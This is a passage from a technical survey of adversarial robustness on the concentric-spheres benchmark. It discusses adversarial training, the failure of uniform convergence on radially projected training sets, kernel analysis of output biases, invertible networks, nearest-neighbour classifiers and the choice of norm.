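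The vote also needs data points from the same cell as the new point. Covering a sphere in 500 dimensions takes more than 10⁴⁰⁰ cells this small, so no data set could have enough points. Głuch and Urbanke suggest sampling uniformly from the cell instead. Nearly all such samples would lie off the spheres, where the original classifier may be wrong even if it is accurate on them.

The method replaces randomised smoothing, a popular defence that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. Głuch and Urbanke constructed a task on which smoothing raises an exponentially small error rate to at least 25%. In smoothing, a misclassified region can affect the votes of exponentially many points around it. The method uses small cells to prevent this.

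### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the training data instead. At each step, PGD searches near every training point for the perturbed version with the highest loss, and the network trains on that version with the original label. *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen, 2020) applied this to the 500-dimensional spheres with R = 1.3.

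Their network had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLUs, like the one in the main experiment, but no batch normalisation. They trained it for 80 rounds of 10 million new points each. The search took 40 steps and could change each coordinate by at most 0.005, which limits the total move to 0.112. The ideal boundary is 0.15 away, so a perfect classifier would label every perturbed point correctly.

They also tested a penalty on the direction of the network's gradient. For each point, they computed the direction to the nearest point of the other sphere, which is along the radius. The penalty pushes the network to respond most strongly in that direction.

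They measure robustness as how far an attack must move the test points to make the network misclassify half of them, which is in effect the median distance to an error. The figures are averages over five runs, each tested on 1,000 points.

| Training | Accuracy | Median distance to an error | Cosine between gradient and radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.099 | 0.659 |
| Adversarial | 100% | 0.126 | 0.851 |
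| Direction penalty | 100% | 0.133 | 0.886 |
| Ideal boundary | 100% | 0.15 | 1 |

Adversarial training closed about half of the gap between the ordinary network and the ideal boundary, and the direction penalty closed about two thirds. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues repeated the test with an attack that uses no gradients, to check that the gains were not merely due to gradients that misled PGD. This attack needed somewhat larger changes than PGD for all three networks, and the networks ranked in the same order.

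The last column explains most of the remaining shortfall. An inner point and the outer point on the same ray are 0.3 apart. If the network's boundary between them is flat and perpendicular to the ray, their distances to the boundary add up to 0.3. If the boundary is flat but tilted, the sum is 0.3 times the cosine of the tilt, so the average distance is 0.15 times the cosine. The measured cosines correspond to tilts of about 49 degrees for ordinary training, 32 for adversarial training and 28 for the direction penalty. They predict average distances of 0.099, 0.128 and 0.133, almost exactly the measured distances.

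These distances are not comparable with the 0.18 that Gilmer and colleagues measured, because this attack could move points off the sphere and toward the boundary between the classes. Without a search confined to the sphere, it is unknown whether adversarial training removes the errors on the sphere or moves them farther away. A perfect score on only 1,000 test points is weak evidence that the errors are gone.

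Chetan and Kwatra later trained a network to predict how far a point is from each class's manifold, rather than which class it belongs to. On 25-dimensional spheres in a 500-dimensional space, the network was far more robust than an ordinary classifier and about as robust as an adversarially trained one. The training data included points off the spheres, so the network learned how the distance changes between and beyond them.

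*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* found that certified training did worse than adversarial training on spheres in 10 dimensions with 500 training points. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the loss over all allowed perturbations, while adversarial training minimises only the highest loss that a search finds. As the gap between the spheres narrowed, the error rate of certified training rose to as much as 30 percentage points above that of adversarial training on ordinary inputs, and 35 percentage points above it on attacked inputs. A likely reason is that the upper bound is loose for ReLUs that a perturbation could switch on or off. A narrow gap requires a more intricate boundary, which puts more ReLUs in that position. The 10-dimensional experiment does not show whether the same happens in 500 dimensions.

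A method can also appear to succeed because the test covers only one sphere. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes another classifier that ignores some of the coordinates and compares the length of the remaining ones to a threshold. If the threshold exceeds 1, the classifier makes no errors on the inner sphere, because inner points have length 1 and ignoring coordinates cannot increase it. For example, if the classifier ignores 100 of the 500 coordinates, a threshold midway between the typical remaining lengths for the two spheres is about 1.03. A manifold attack on the inner sphere would find no errors, but a typical outer point would be only about 0.25 from an error on its own sphere.

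### How much of the solution each method builds in

The methods with the best results on the spheres also assume the most about them.

| Method | Assumed in advance | Result on the spheres |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic network | The boundary is an ellipsoid centred on the origin | No errors, with unlimited data |
| Graph features | Euclidean distance matters; a threshold based on both radii | Proof of exponentially few errors in high dimensions |
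| MCMC with a symmetry prior | Squared coordinates matter, with similar weights | Worst point found classified correctly, from 1,000 examples |
| Direction penalty | The exact direction to the other class | 89% of the ideal distance |
| Adversarial training | A safe size for perturbations | 84% of the ideal distance |
| Votes within cells | An accurate classifier and the distance between the classes | A guaranteed distance of about 10⁻⁷ |

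Of the methods that worked in experiments at n = 500, adversarial training assumes the least, but it used 800 million training points. Bekasov and Murray needed only 1,000 because their model already included the squares of the coordinates and, in its best version, the symmetry between them.

Methods can sometimes learn such knowledge from the data. The graph features need labels only for the final linear classifier, and the three typical distances would be visible in a histogram of unlabelled points. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the direction to the other sphere, and its estimates had an average cosine of 0.874 with the true direction. But they used the exact direction for the penalty on the spheres, so the penalty's 89% does not show how well an estimated direction would work there.

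Similarly, the data favoured the symmetry prior over the original prior, but Bekasov and Murray thought of trying it because they already knew that the boundary was a sphere. They say that finding priors that capture the symmetries of real problems is an important direction for research.

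## Why ReLU networks handle radius poorly

The most successful methods on the spheres start from something close to a point's length, such as its squared coordinates or its distances to other points, while a ReLU network starts from weighted sums of the coordinates. How well the network can use length depends on its biases, the constants that its units add to these sums.

### Networks without biases

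Suppose all the biases are zero, and multiply the input x by a positive number c. Every weighted sum in the first hidden layer grows by the factor c. A ReLU passes this factor on, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. The same happens in every later layer, so the whole network satisfies

f(cx) = c·f(x).

A ReLU network without biases gives x and 1.3x the same label, because multiplying the input by 1.3 also multiplies the output by 1.3, and the sign of the output determines the class. If x is on the inner sphere, 1.3x is on the outer one, so the network classifies exactly one of them correctly. All directions and both classes are equally likely, so it gets exactly half the data wrong, however many layers and weights it has. The best hyperplane does slightly better, with 53% accuracy, because it doesn't have to pass through the origin.

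A ReLU network can therefore separate the spheres only by using its biases. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) makes the general point that a network whose biases start at zero must change them during training to learn almost any function of interest. In Gilmer and colleagues' main experiment, batch normalisation also supplied biases, since it subtracts a mean from each unit's input and adds a learned number.

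The quadratic network needs a constant too. Without b, its score w·|Wx|² has the same sign for every input, so it cannot fit the training data. Unlike the quadratic network, a wide ReLU network without biases can fit the data without using length, because every training point lies in its own direction and the network can assign a label to each direction. But it then misclassifies every training point that is moved along its ray from the origin to the other sphere.

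A ReLU network can solve the task with a single bias at the output. *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks* (2023) proves that ReLU networks with two hidden layers and no biases can approximate any continuous function that satisfies f(cx) = c·f(x), such as length. If a network computes length to within 13%, the output bias can separate radii of 1 and 1.3 without any errors.

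Even random hidden weights give a good estimate of length. If a unit's weights are independent standard normal numbers, its average output is |x|/√(2π), whatever the direction of x. With 100,000 such units in 1,000 dimensions, the sum of their outputs estimates the length of a typical point to within about 0.5%. A threshold at 1.05 would separate spheres of radius 1 and 1.1, since each radius is about ten standard deviations from the threshold.

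This random network would still make errors on both spheres. The average of its 100,000 weight vectors has a length of about 0.1. In the direction of that average, the network overestimates length by 13%, so it labels the point there on the inner sphere "outer". A typical inner point has to move only about 0.4 along its sphere to reach such an error.

### The radially projected training set

A trained network does not necessarily estimate the length of its input. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained ReLU networks on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Each network had one hidden layer of 100,000 units, giving it about 100 million weights. They used training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points and minimised cross-entropy by stochastic gradient descent until the network classified 99% of the points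 by a wide margin.

The error rate on new random points fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of training points. Sixteen times as much data reduced it to about a quarter.

Nagarajan and Kolter then built a second test set from the training data. They moved each inner training point outwards along its ray to the outer sphere, moved each outer one inwards to the inner sphere, and switched the labels to match. The network misclassified every point in this set, even when it contained about 60,000 points, although the training procedure was not designed to produce these errors.

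Two-dimensional slices through the input space show how this is possible. In a slice through two training points, the decision boundary bends so far away from each point that the nearest point on the opposite sphere is misclassified. In a slice through two random test points, the boundary is irregular but very likely to lie between the spheres. The network has in effect extended each training point's label along the ray from the origin through that point, past the radius where the label should change.

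*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) explains how the result differs from that of Gilmer and colleagues. The manifold attack starts from random test points and follows the gradient to find errors, while the projected set starts from the training points and uses a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the network. Because of these differences, neither finding implies the other.

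The two kinds of error also lie in different places. With 65,000 training points in 1,000 dimensions, a random point on either sphere is typically at least 1.3 from the nearest projected training point on that sphere. The misclassified region around each projected point would therefore have to be very wide to explain why every typical point has an error close to it. Regions that wide would also make a low error rate on new points unlikely.

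### Why the projected set defeats a common kind of proof

Nagarajan and Kolter wanted to test a standard way of explaining why a trained network does well on new data. If a classifier is chosen in advance, its error rate on N random points is a good estimate of its true error rate, by the law of large numbers. But a trained network depends on those same points, so it might fit them by accident and do badly on others.

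Uniform convergence is the usual way around this problem. Instead of studying one classifier, the theorist considers every classifier that training could produce, and proves that for nearly all training sets the measured error rate is close to the true one for all of them at once. The guarantee then holds for whichever classifier training picks. In symbols, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set S,

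|true error of h − error of h on S| ≤ ε for every classifier h in the collection.

A smaller collection of classifiers usually allows a smaller ε. Many earlier papers tried to shrink the collection by showing that gradient descent prefers certain networks, such as those with small weights. Nagarajan and Kolter shrink it as far as possible, to the networks that training produces from typical training sets. They show that ε is still close to 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

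The argument depends on a symmetry of the spheres. Because all directions are equally likely and both classes are equally likely, a radially projected training set S′ has exactly the same distribution as an ordinary training set S.

The guarantee may exclude a share δ of unusual training sets, so at most a share 2δ of training sets S are either excluded themselves or have an excluded projection S′. If δ is small, and training nearly always gives an accurate network that misclassifies S′, this must happen for some S where neither S nor S′ is excluded. The guarantee then has to cover the error on S′ of the network trained on S. That network's true error rate is close to zero, but it gets all of S′ wrong, so ε has to be close to 1.

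Nagarajan's thesis gives a simpler example of uniform convergence failing. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with mean zero, and a learner outputs a classifier that is right everywhere except at −x for each training point x. These exceptions have probability zero, so the classifier's true error rate is zero. But the set of points −x is as likely as the training set, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. Uniform convergence therefore cannot give a useful bound on this learner's error.

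The total failure on S′ for the spheres is an experimental observation, but Nagarajan and Kolter also prove a similar failure for a linear classifier whose inputs have a few informative coordinates and very many random ones. Training gives the informative coordinates the right weights, but it also adds up the random coordinates of all the training points, signed by their labels. This sum hardly affects a new point, because the new point's random coordinates are nearly perpendicular to it. For a training point with its random coordinates reversed, the sum outweighs the informative coordinates and reverses the classifier's answer.

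They conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has many microscopic fluctuations, whose locations depend on the training set. They note that their proofs apply only to guarantees that bound the difference in both directions, as existing methods do, and don't rule out that such guarantees could work for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. Other kinds of guarantee may also work where uniform convergence fails, and *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) derives some for such settings.

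The spheres experiment is also sensitive to its settings. According to Nagarajan, the network misclassifies the projected set this completely only if it has enough weights or input dimensions relative to the number of training points. When the outer radius is 2 instead of 1.1, the trained network makes no errors on either the test data or the projected set.

### What an infinitely wide network does

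Bachmann and colleagues found a mathematical reason for the failure by studying infinitely wide networks, whose training has an exact solution. The solution uses the neural tangent kernel K(x, x′), which measures how much a small training step at x′ changes the output at x. The kernel is the dot product of two gradients of the output with respect to all the weights, one taken at x and the other at x′.

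In an ordinary network the kernel changes during training, but in the limit of infinite width it stays fixed. If such a network trains on squared error until it fits the data, it computes

f(x) = K(x, X)·K(X, X)⁻¹·y,

where X stands for the training points, y for their labels, and K(X, X) for the table of kernel values between all pairs of training points. Bachmann and colleagues use the label 1 for the inner sphere and −1 for the outer, so in this analysis a positive output means "inner".

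They set all the hidden biases to zero and keep only the bias at the output, which starts as a random number with standard deviation β. The kernel is then a part C(x, x′), which scales with x like any ReLU network without biases, plus the constant β²:

K(cx, x′) = c·C(x, x′) + β² = c·K(x, x′) + (1 − c)·β².

Putting this into the formula for f gives

f(cx) = c·f(x) + (1 − c)·b,

where b is β² times the sum of the entries of K(X, X)⁻¹·y. Setting c to zero shows that b is the output of the trained network at the origin. The same formula holds for any ReLU network whose only bias is at the output, with b as that bias after training. If b is zero, it reduces to f(cx) = c·f(x), and the network cannot separate the spheres.

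The inner and outer spheres have radii 1 and R. The infinitely wide network fits every training label exactly, so f is −1 at each outer training point. Moving such a point to the inner sphere means c = 1/R, which changes the output to −1/R + (1 − 1/R)·b. This should be positive, which requires b > 1/(R − 1). At each inner training point f is 1, and moving the point to the outer sphere means c = R, which changes the output to R − (R − 1)·b. This should be negative, which requires b > R/(R − 1).

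Neither condition depends on the individual point. All the outer training points therefore become correct at the same value of b, and all the inner ones at a slightly higher value. If q is the share of the data on the inner sphere, only three accuracies are possible on the projected set:

| Output at the origin, b | Accuracy on the projected set |
|---|---|
| Below 1/(R − 1) | 0 |
| Between 1/(R − 1) and R/(R − 1) | 1 − q |
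| Above R/(R − 1) | 1 |

The total failure that Nagarajan and Kolter observed corresponds to the first row. For their radii of 1 and 1.1, b would have to exceed 11 to get the whole projected set right, although the labels are only 1 and −1. For the radii of 1 and 1.3 that Gilmer and colleagues used, a value of about 4.3 is enough, and for an outer radius of 2, a value of 2 is enough. This fits Nagarajan's report that the failure disappears at an outer radius of 2, even though the network in that report had finite width and was trained on cross-entropy.

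### More data or a larger output bias

The value of b depends on the number of training points. Bachmann and colleagues show that, for a version of the kernel averaged over random training sets, b approaches (R + 1)/(R − 1) as the training set grows, with the same limit at every network depth they consider. A perfect solution needs this value, because an output that falls linearly from 1 at radius 1 to −1 at radius R in every direction equals (R + 1)/(R − 1) at the origin and crosses zero midway between the spheres.

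The output bias b is much smaller when the network is trained on little data. In high dimensions, a few random training points are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the network can fit each label by the point's direction and hardly needs the bias. As the sphere fills with points of both classes, direction becomes less useful for telling the classes apart, and the network has to rely more on length.

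Bachmann and colleagues tested the theory on spheres of radius 1 and 1.11 in 100 dimensions, where the thresholds for b are about 9.1 and 10.1. They computed the accuracy of an infinitely wide three-layer network as they increased the number of training points. On small training sets, the network misclassified the whole projected set. Accuracy then rose in sharp steps at the sample sizes the theory predicts and ended at 100%. Deeper networks behaved the same way. Training only the last layer required less data than training every layer.

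A larger β has a similar effect without more data. Training can then change the output bias more easily, so b rises. In an experiment with a fixed training set that gave a complete failure at small β, increasing β raised accuracy on the projected set to 100% and improved accuracy on new data. Bachmann and colleagues found the same steps when they increased the initial size of the bias in a finite network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained by ordinary gradient descent on squared error.

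However, for a given training set, b levels off as β grows, and it may level off too low. An extreme case with R = 1.11 has one training point on each sphere, at right angles to each other, and a network with one hidden layer, where only the last layer is trained. The formula then gives a b of at most about 0.15 for any β, so the network still fails on both projected points.

The remedy also compares well with Nagarajan and Kolter's suggestion that, if a network is the sum of a simple part and a noisy part, one might keep only the simple part. Bachmann and colleagues split the trained network into components given by the eigenvectors of its kernel matrix K(X, X) and kept the one that matched the labels best. This component classified the training and test data perfectly, but with a small output bias and a small training set it still failed on the projected set. None of the other combinations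 they tried did better.

### Whether the failure is specific to the spheres

The class depends only on a point's radius, but a ReLU network with a small output bias relies on direction. Bachmann and colleagues therefore conclude that the failure does not reveal a deeper problem with neural networks. They argue that the directions of real data contain plenty of information, so the result does not apply directly to other datasets.

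This explanation is convincing for the spheres because it accounts for the all-or-nothing accuracies, predicts the sample sizes at which they change, and provides a remedy that works in a finite network. Its main weakness is that it assumes all hidden biases are zero, when nonzero biases give a network other ways to respond to radius.

The analysis by Bachmann and colleagues explains one example of the failure but not the others, so it is less convincing as an answer to Nagarajan and Kolter's wider conjecture. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example fails because of the accumulated random coordinates of the training points, and its classes differ only in direction, not in length. A larger output bias would not help there, because reversing the random coordinates changes the output by far more than any constant that leaves both classes correctly labelled.

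### Whether a larger bias removes errors on the sphere

Bachmann and colleagues measured accuracy on the training data, new random points and the projected set. They did not run a manifold attack, so their experiments do not show whether the remedy also removes the errors that such an attack finds.

The theory suggests that it need not. A ReLU network whose only bias is at the output can be written as

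f(x) = |x|·g(direction of x) + b.

With the inner sphere as the positive class, the network classifies both spheres without error exactly when g lies between −b and −b/R in every direction. The training and projected sets together test this condition only in the random directions of the training points. g can satisfy the condition in millions of these directions but violate it in others that random points almost never come near.

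The network with random hidden weights, for example, has an ideal output bias and estimates length accurately enough to classify essentially any projected training set perfectly, but a typical point on the inner sphere is only about 0.4 from an error. The network's estimate of length doesn't hold in every direction, and changing the output bias can't fix this. A moderate change would only replace errors on one sphere with errors on the other.

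A larger bias could still help indirectly. If the network can fit the labels mainly through length, g may vary less between directions, which would reduce the number of errors and increase the distance to them. A manifold attack on the same networks at several values of β would measure this effect.

### An invertible network that ignores radius

Even with a much wider gap between the spheres, a network may not use radius fully. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) used spheres of radius 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions. Like *Adversarial Attack Type I*, it tried to change an input's true label without changing the network's answer.

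To do this, they built an invertible network. Every layer can be run backwards, so the network turns the 100 input coordinates into 100 outputs without losing any information. The classifier uses the first few outputs as class scores, one for each class, and ignores the rest. They trained the network on 500,000 points with cross-entropy loss, and it classified all of them and 100,000 new points correctly.

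The attack takes the class scores from one input and the outputs that the classifier ignores from another, then runs the network backwards on the combination, with no gradient search. This produces a new input with exactly the same class scores as the first, and therefore the same predicted probabilities. If class scores captured everything about the radius, the new input would have to belong to the same class as the first.

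Jacobsen and colleagues plotted the classifier's decisions on a slice through a data point and one of these constructed inputs. Within that slice, they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's prediction. The network therefore classified some points with a length of 10 as "inner", although it had made no mistakes on 100,000 random ones. The spheres are 9 units apart, so these changes are large, but the misclassified outer points are still errors on the data manifold, like those that a manifold attack finds.

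The large gap helps explain how a network can ignore so much of the input. Consider a classifier that uses only 20 of the 100 coordinates and labels a point "outer" if their squares add up to more than 1. It never misclassifies an inner point, and it misclassifies fewer than one in 10 billion random outer points. Because the other 80 coordinates don't affect the label, an inner point can be moved along them to the outer sphere and still be classified as inner. With radii of 1 and 1.3, a classifier that used so few coordinates would make frequent errors, so training would tend to make it use more of them.

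The wide gap therefore makes the projected training set easier, because the required output bias is smaller, but it also lets a network leave more of the input unused. A network could do well on the projected set and still fail under the attack by Jacobsen and colleagues, which searches for the unused directions instead of following the rays of the training points.

The invertible network still carried the missing information in the outputs that the first classifier ignored. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier, a ReLU network with three layers of 1,000 units, on those outputs. It also reached 100% accuracy on training and new data, and it did not fail in the slice where the first classifier did. The first classifier's failure therefore did not come from a shortage of data or from an inability to represent the radius.

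"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes networks' insensitivity to some class-relevant changes in the input to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards class scores that predict the label but gives no incentive to include further evidence once the prediction is good enough. The paper proposes an additional loss term as a remedy. A second classifier tries to predict the class from the outputs that classification ignores, and the main network trains to prevent this, which forces the information about the class into the class scores. The paper tests the remedy on images of handwritten digits but not on the spheres.

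## Points off the spheres, nearest neighbours and the choice of norm

The manifold attack searches only the spheres, where the data lie. A classifier can get every point on the spheres right and still misclassify points just off them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that such errors are a key source of adversarial examples in general, and that they become easier to find as the number of directions leading away from the data increases.

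### Errors beside the data

In their model, the data of each class lie on a k-dimensional surface in n-dimensional space. The codimension, n − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. An attacker may move any point on the surface by up to ε in any direction, and the point keeps its label. To resist this attack, a classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the surface. The tube has n dimensions even if the surface has only one or two, so high accuracy on the surface is weak evidence of accuracy in most of the tube.

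The concentric spheres have codimension 1, and the one direction that leads off them is also the direction in which the class changes. Image data have a far higher codimension. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the natural images in each CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 of 3,072 dimensions.

Training can leave a network's behaviour off the surface almost random. Suppose some coordinate is zero in every training point. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so the weights on this coordinate get no gradient and keep their random starting values. They don't affect the network's output on the data, but they do affect it when an attacker changes the coordinate. If there are hundreds of such coordinates, an attacker can choose a direction in which many small random effects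 add up. This can't happen on the spheres, because every coordinate varies and training adjusts all the weights.

Two papers prove versions of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) shows that a larger gap between the dimension of the data and the dimension of the space containing it makes a network more vulnerable to moves off the data, without reducing its accuracy on new data. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, moving along a single direction perpendicular to the data can change the network's label for any data point. One assumption is a codimension of at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²n), where m is the number of hidden units. For 100 hidden units, this is about 64,000, far more than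 in any experiment described here.

Unlike the cap limit, the off-surface account also applies to classifiers that make no errors on the data. But it can't explain the errors that the manifold attack finds on the spheres. Salvatore and colleagues raise a similar objection for image data, citing adversarial examples that Stutz and colleagues found on the data manifold.

### Circles and planes in many dimensions

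Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested their account on two datasets that stay the same while the space around them gains dimensions. The first is two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, with 1,000 random training points on each. All coordinates beyond the first two are zero. The ideal boundary is at distance 1 from both circles.

The experiments used networks with one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, attacked by single-step and repeated gradient methods with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Averaged over 20 training runs, robustness fell steadily as the codimension rose. Neighbouring training points on the circles are on average less than 0.02 apart, so a shortage of data on the circles can't explain the decline.

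They also measured the direction of single-step attacks of length 1. The table shows how many were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, next to the share of random directions that would be.

| Codimension | Attacks | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell see these angles as evidence that adversarial perturbations point off the data. The comparison with random directions supports this only when the codimension is low. At codimension 500, almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a circle, and the attack directions were slightly less perpendicular than random ones. The circle's radius is also perpendicular to it and leads towards the other class, so the angles don't show how far the attacks left the plane.

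The second dataset consists of two parallel squares, 20 units wide and 2 units apart. The 450 training points form a grid that leaves no point of either square more than 1 unit from a training point. The networks were adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 1 unit, the distance from each square to the ideal boundary. Perturbations smaller than that still caused misclassifications, and the size needed fell as the codimension rose.

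Adversarial training covers only a ball around each training point, and these balls fill little of the tube. For this grid, they fill at most about π/n of it, which is 26% at codimension 10 and 0.6% at codimension 500. Increasing the training set to 6,498 points clearly helped at low codimension but helped only a little at high codimension.

In a follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replaced the balls with Voronoi cells. The Voronoi cell of a training point contains everything closer to it than to any other training point. In practice they enforced this constraint only against nearby training points of other classes, so the attack could move a point until it came closer to one of those. They scored each method by its average accuracy over a range of attack sizes. The cells raised the score from 0.94 to 0.99 at codimension 10, and from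 0.87 to 0.92 at codimension 500. Robustness still fell as codimension increased under both methods.

### Why nearest neighbours fail on the spheres

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each point the label of the closest training point. It had essentially perfect accuracy on both the circles and the squares, at every codimension, against attacks that fooled the networks. On the circles, this is because moving a point out of the plane adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point, so its nearest neighbour stays the same.

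Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove a general guarantee. Let r be the distance from the ideal boundary to the closest data, which is 0.15 on the spheres. A point that an attacker has moved by ε is still at least 2r − ε from the other class. Suppose every point of the surface has a training point of its own class within δ. The moved point is then at most ε + δ from a training point with the correct label, so the classifier is right whenever

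δ ≤ 2(r − ε).

In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg and colleagues give nearest neighbours as an example of a common method that fails on the spheres. Outer points are typically closer to inner points (a distance of 1.64) than to one another (1.84), so the classifier labels almost everything "inner" and is right half the time.

Statisticians had already described this failure. *Robust nearest-neighbor methods for classifying high-dimensional data* (Chan and Hall, 2009) shows that if two classes have the same mean but different variances, and the number of training points stays fixed as the dimension grows, the nearest neighbour classifier eventually assigns every point to the class with the smaller variance. *On high-dimensional modifications of the nearest neighbor classifier* (Ghosh, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on two normal distributions with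 standard deviations 1 and 2. In high dimensions, their samples lie close to two concentric spheres, one twice the radius of the other. With 50 training points, the error rate was close to 50% in high dimensions, although the best possible error rate falls to zero.

The guarantee and the failure are compatible because the guarantee holds only with far more data than anyone could collect. Even without an attack, it requires an outer training point within 0.3 of every point on the outer sphere. In 500 dimensions, a cap of that radius covers about 10⁻³²¹ of the sphere, so covering the whole sphere takes at least 10³²¹ training points.

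Typical points need fewer, because the nearest inner training point is rarely directly below them. The squared distance from an outer test point to a training point at an angle θ from it is 2.69 − 2.6·cos θ if the training point is inner and 3.38 − 3.38·cos θ if it is outer. At the same angle, the outer one is closer only if cos θ exceeds 1.15/1.3, which means θ is below about 28 degrees. Random sampling typically takes about 10¹⁶⁷ points on each sphere to produce a training point that close in direction. The main ReLU network saw about 25 million points from each sphere. With that many, the nearest outer training point is typically about 1.61 away and the nearest inner one about 1.44.

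The number of points needed roughly doubles with each added dimension. In ten dimensions, several thousand points on each sphere are enough for a typical outer point. Spheres whose surface has 20 dimensions need about 40 million. Placing these spheres in a larger space, with all the extra coordinates zero, doesn't change the number because it doesn't change any distances. Nearest neighbours can therefore work when the codimension is high, but not when the surface itself has hundreds of dimensions.

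Other results on nearest neighbours fit this pattern. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) gives conditions under which non-parametric methods become as robust as possible on well-separated classes, but only as the amount of data goes to infinity. *Is the k-NN classifier in high dimensions affected by the curse* (2011) notes that an approximate version of the classifier needs a number of points that grows exponentially with the dimension when the data come from a high-dimensional distribution such as the normal.

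Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe the spheres in the original experiment as "under-sampled". This is true by the standard of their guarantee, but no possible training set could meet that standard. The quadratic network learned a perfect boundary from vastly fewer points than the guarantee requires, because its design lets it apply what it learns in some directions to all the others. Methods that rely only on nearby points need dense sampling.

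The same problem would affect training with Voronoi cells. If x is an inner training point, then 1.3x is on the outer sphere. It is 0.3 from x but typically about 1.6 or more from the nearest outer training point, so it belongs to the cell of x. The method would train the network to call this outer point "inner", which is the mistake that Nagarajan and Kolter found on the radially projected training set.

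Ghosh and colleagues propose subtracting, from each distance to a training point, half the average distance between training points of that point's class, then choosing the class with the smallest result. They prove that the error rate of this corrected rule falls to zero as the dimension grows, even if the classes differ only in scale. On the spheres, an inner point typically gets 0.707 for the inner class and 0.721 for the outer, and an outer point gets 0.933 and 0.919 respectively. The correct class has the smaller value in both cases, but only by 0.014. At n = 500, individual distances vary by 0.03 to 0.04, so the corrected rule would still make many errors.

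### The best boundary and the choice of norm

The ideal boundary between the spheres is at radius 1.15 when attacks are limited by Euclidean length. A ReLU network can only approximate this boundary with flat pieces, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the number of pieces must grow exponentially with the dimension. Their printed formula uses a radius of 1.15 where it should use the inner radius of the shell in which the boundary may lie. With that corrected, a network that makes no errors on either sphere needs at least about 10⁴² pieces in 500 dimensions, and one that also resists every move of up to 0.1 needs more than 10¹⁸¹. These numbers are less prohibitive than they look, because a first layer of 1,000 ReLUs can divide a 500-dimensional space into about 10³⁰⁰ regions.

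Many attacks on image classifiers instead limit the largest change to any coordinate, which is called the maximum norm of the perturbation. Theorem 1 of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell shows that, in this norm, the boundary midway between the spheres is not a sphere.

Their proof finds one point of this boundary by fitting a cube between the spheres:

1. Start at the north pole of the inner sphere, where one coordinate is 1 and the others are 0.
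2. Place a cube of half-width Δ on the pole, so that the centre of its bottom face touches the inner sphere.
3. Enlarge the cube until its top corners touch the outer sphere.

In the maximum norm, the centre of the cube is then at distance Δ from both spheres, so it lies on the boundary. A top corner has one coordinate of size 1 + 2Δ and n − 1 of size Δ, which gives

(n − 1)Δ² + (1 + 2Δ)² = R².

For n = 500 and R = 1.3, Δ is about 0.033. The centre is directly above the pole, so its Euclidean distance from the inner sphere is also about 0.033, whereas the spherical boundary is 0.15 away. As n grows, Δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

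The boundary comes this close only near the coordinate axes. In a random direction at n = 500, the boundary is about 0.145 from the inner sphere, almost as far as the spherical boundary, and this distance hardly changes as n grows. The proof's remark that most of the boundary approaches the inner sphere is therefore wrong. The largest coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere is only about 0.14, so random points practically never come near an axis.

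Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude from the theorem that no single boundary can in general be optimally robust in every norm. The spheres don't establish this under the paper's own definition of robustness, which is the smallest distance from any data point to the boundary. One point on the inner sphere has all 500 coordinates equal to 0.0447, and one on the outer sphere has all 500 equal to 0.0581, so every boundary that separates the classes must come within 0.0067 of one of these points in the maximum norm. The spherical boundary never comes closer than that to any data point, because changing 500 coordinates by less than 0.0067 each moves a point by less than 0.15. It is therefore optimal in both the maximum and Euclidean norms. The trade-off appears only if the boundary has to be midway between the classes everywhere, including near the axes.

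Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained networks on concentric spheres to resist per-coordinate changes, and found that the networks became less robust to Euclidean attacks as the dimension grew. If the test points were random, the dips near the axes are unlikely to explain this loss of robustness.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use the theorem to dispute Schott and colleagues' explanation of results on MNIST digits. Madry and colleagues had trained a network to resist per-coordinate changes. Schott and colleagues found that Euclidean attacks reduced its accuracy to 35%, and they attributed this to overfitting to one norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the network did what it was trained to do. They point out that a model by Schott and colleagues has the opposite weakness, with 80% accuracy under Euclidean attacks but 8% under per-coordinate ones. These results show that training against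 one kind of attack need not protect against another, but they don't show that a classifier robust to both is impossible.

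## Testing the limit on image data

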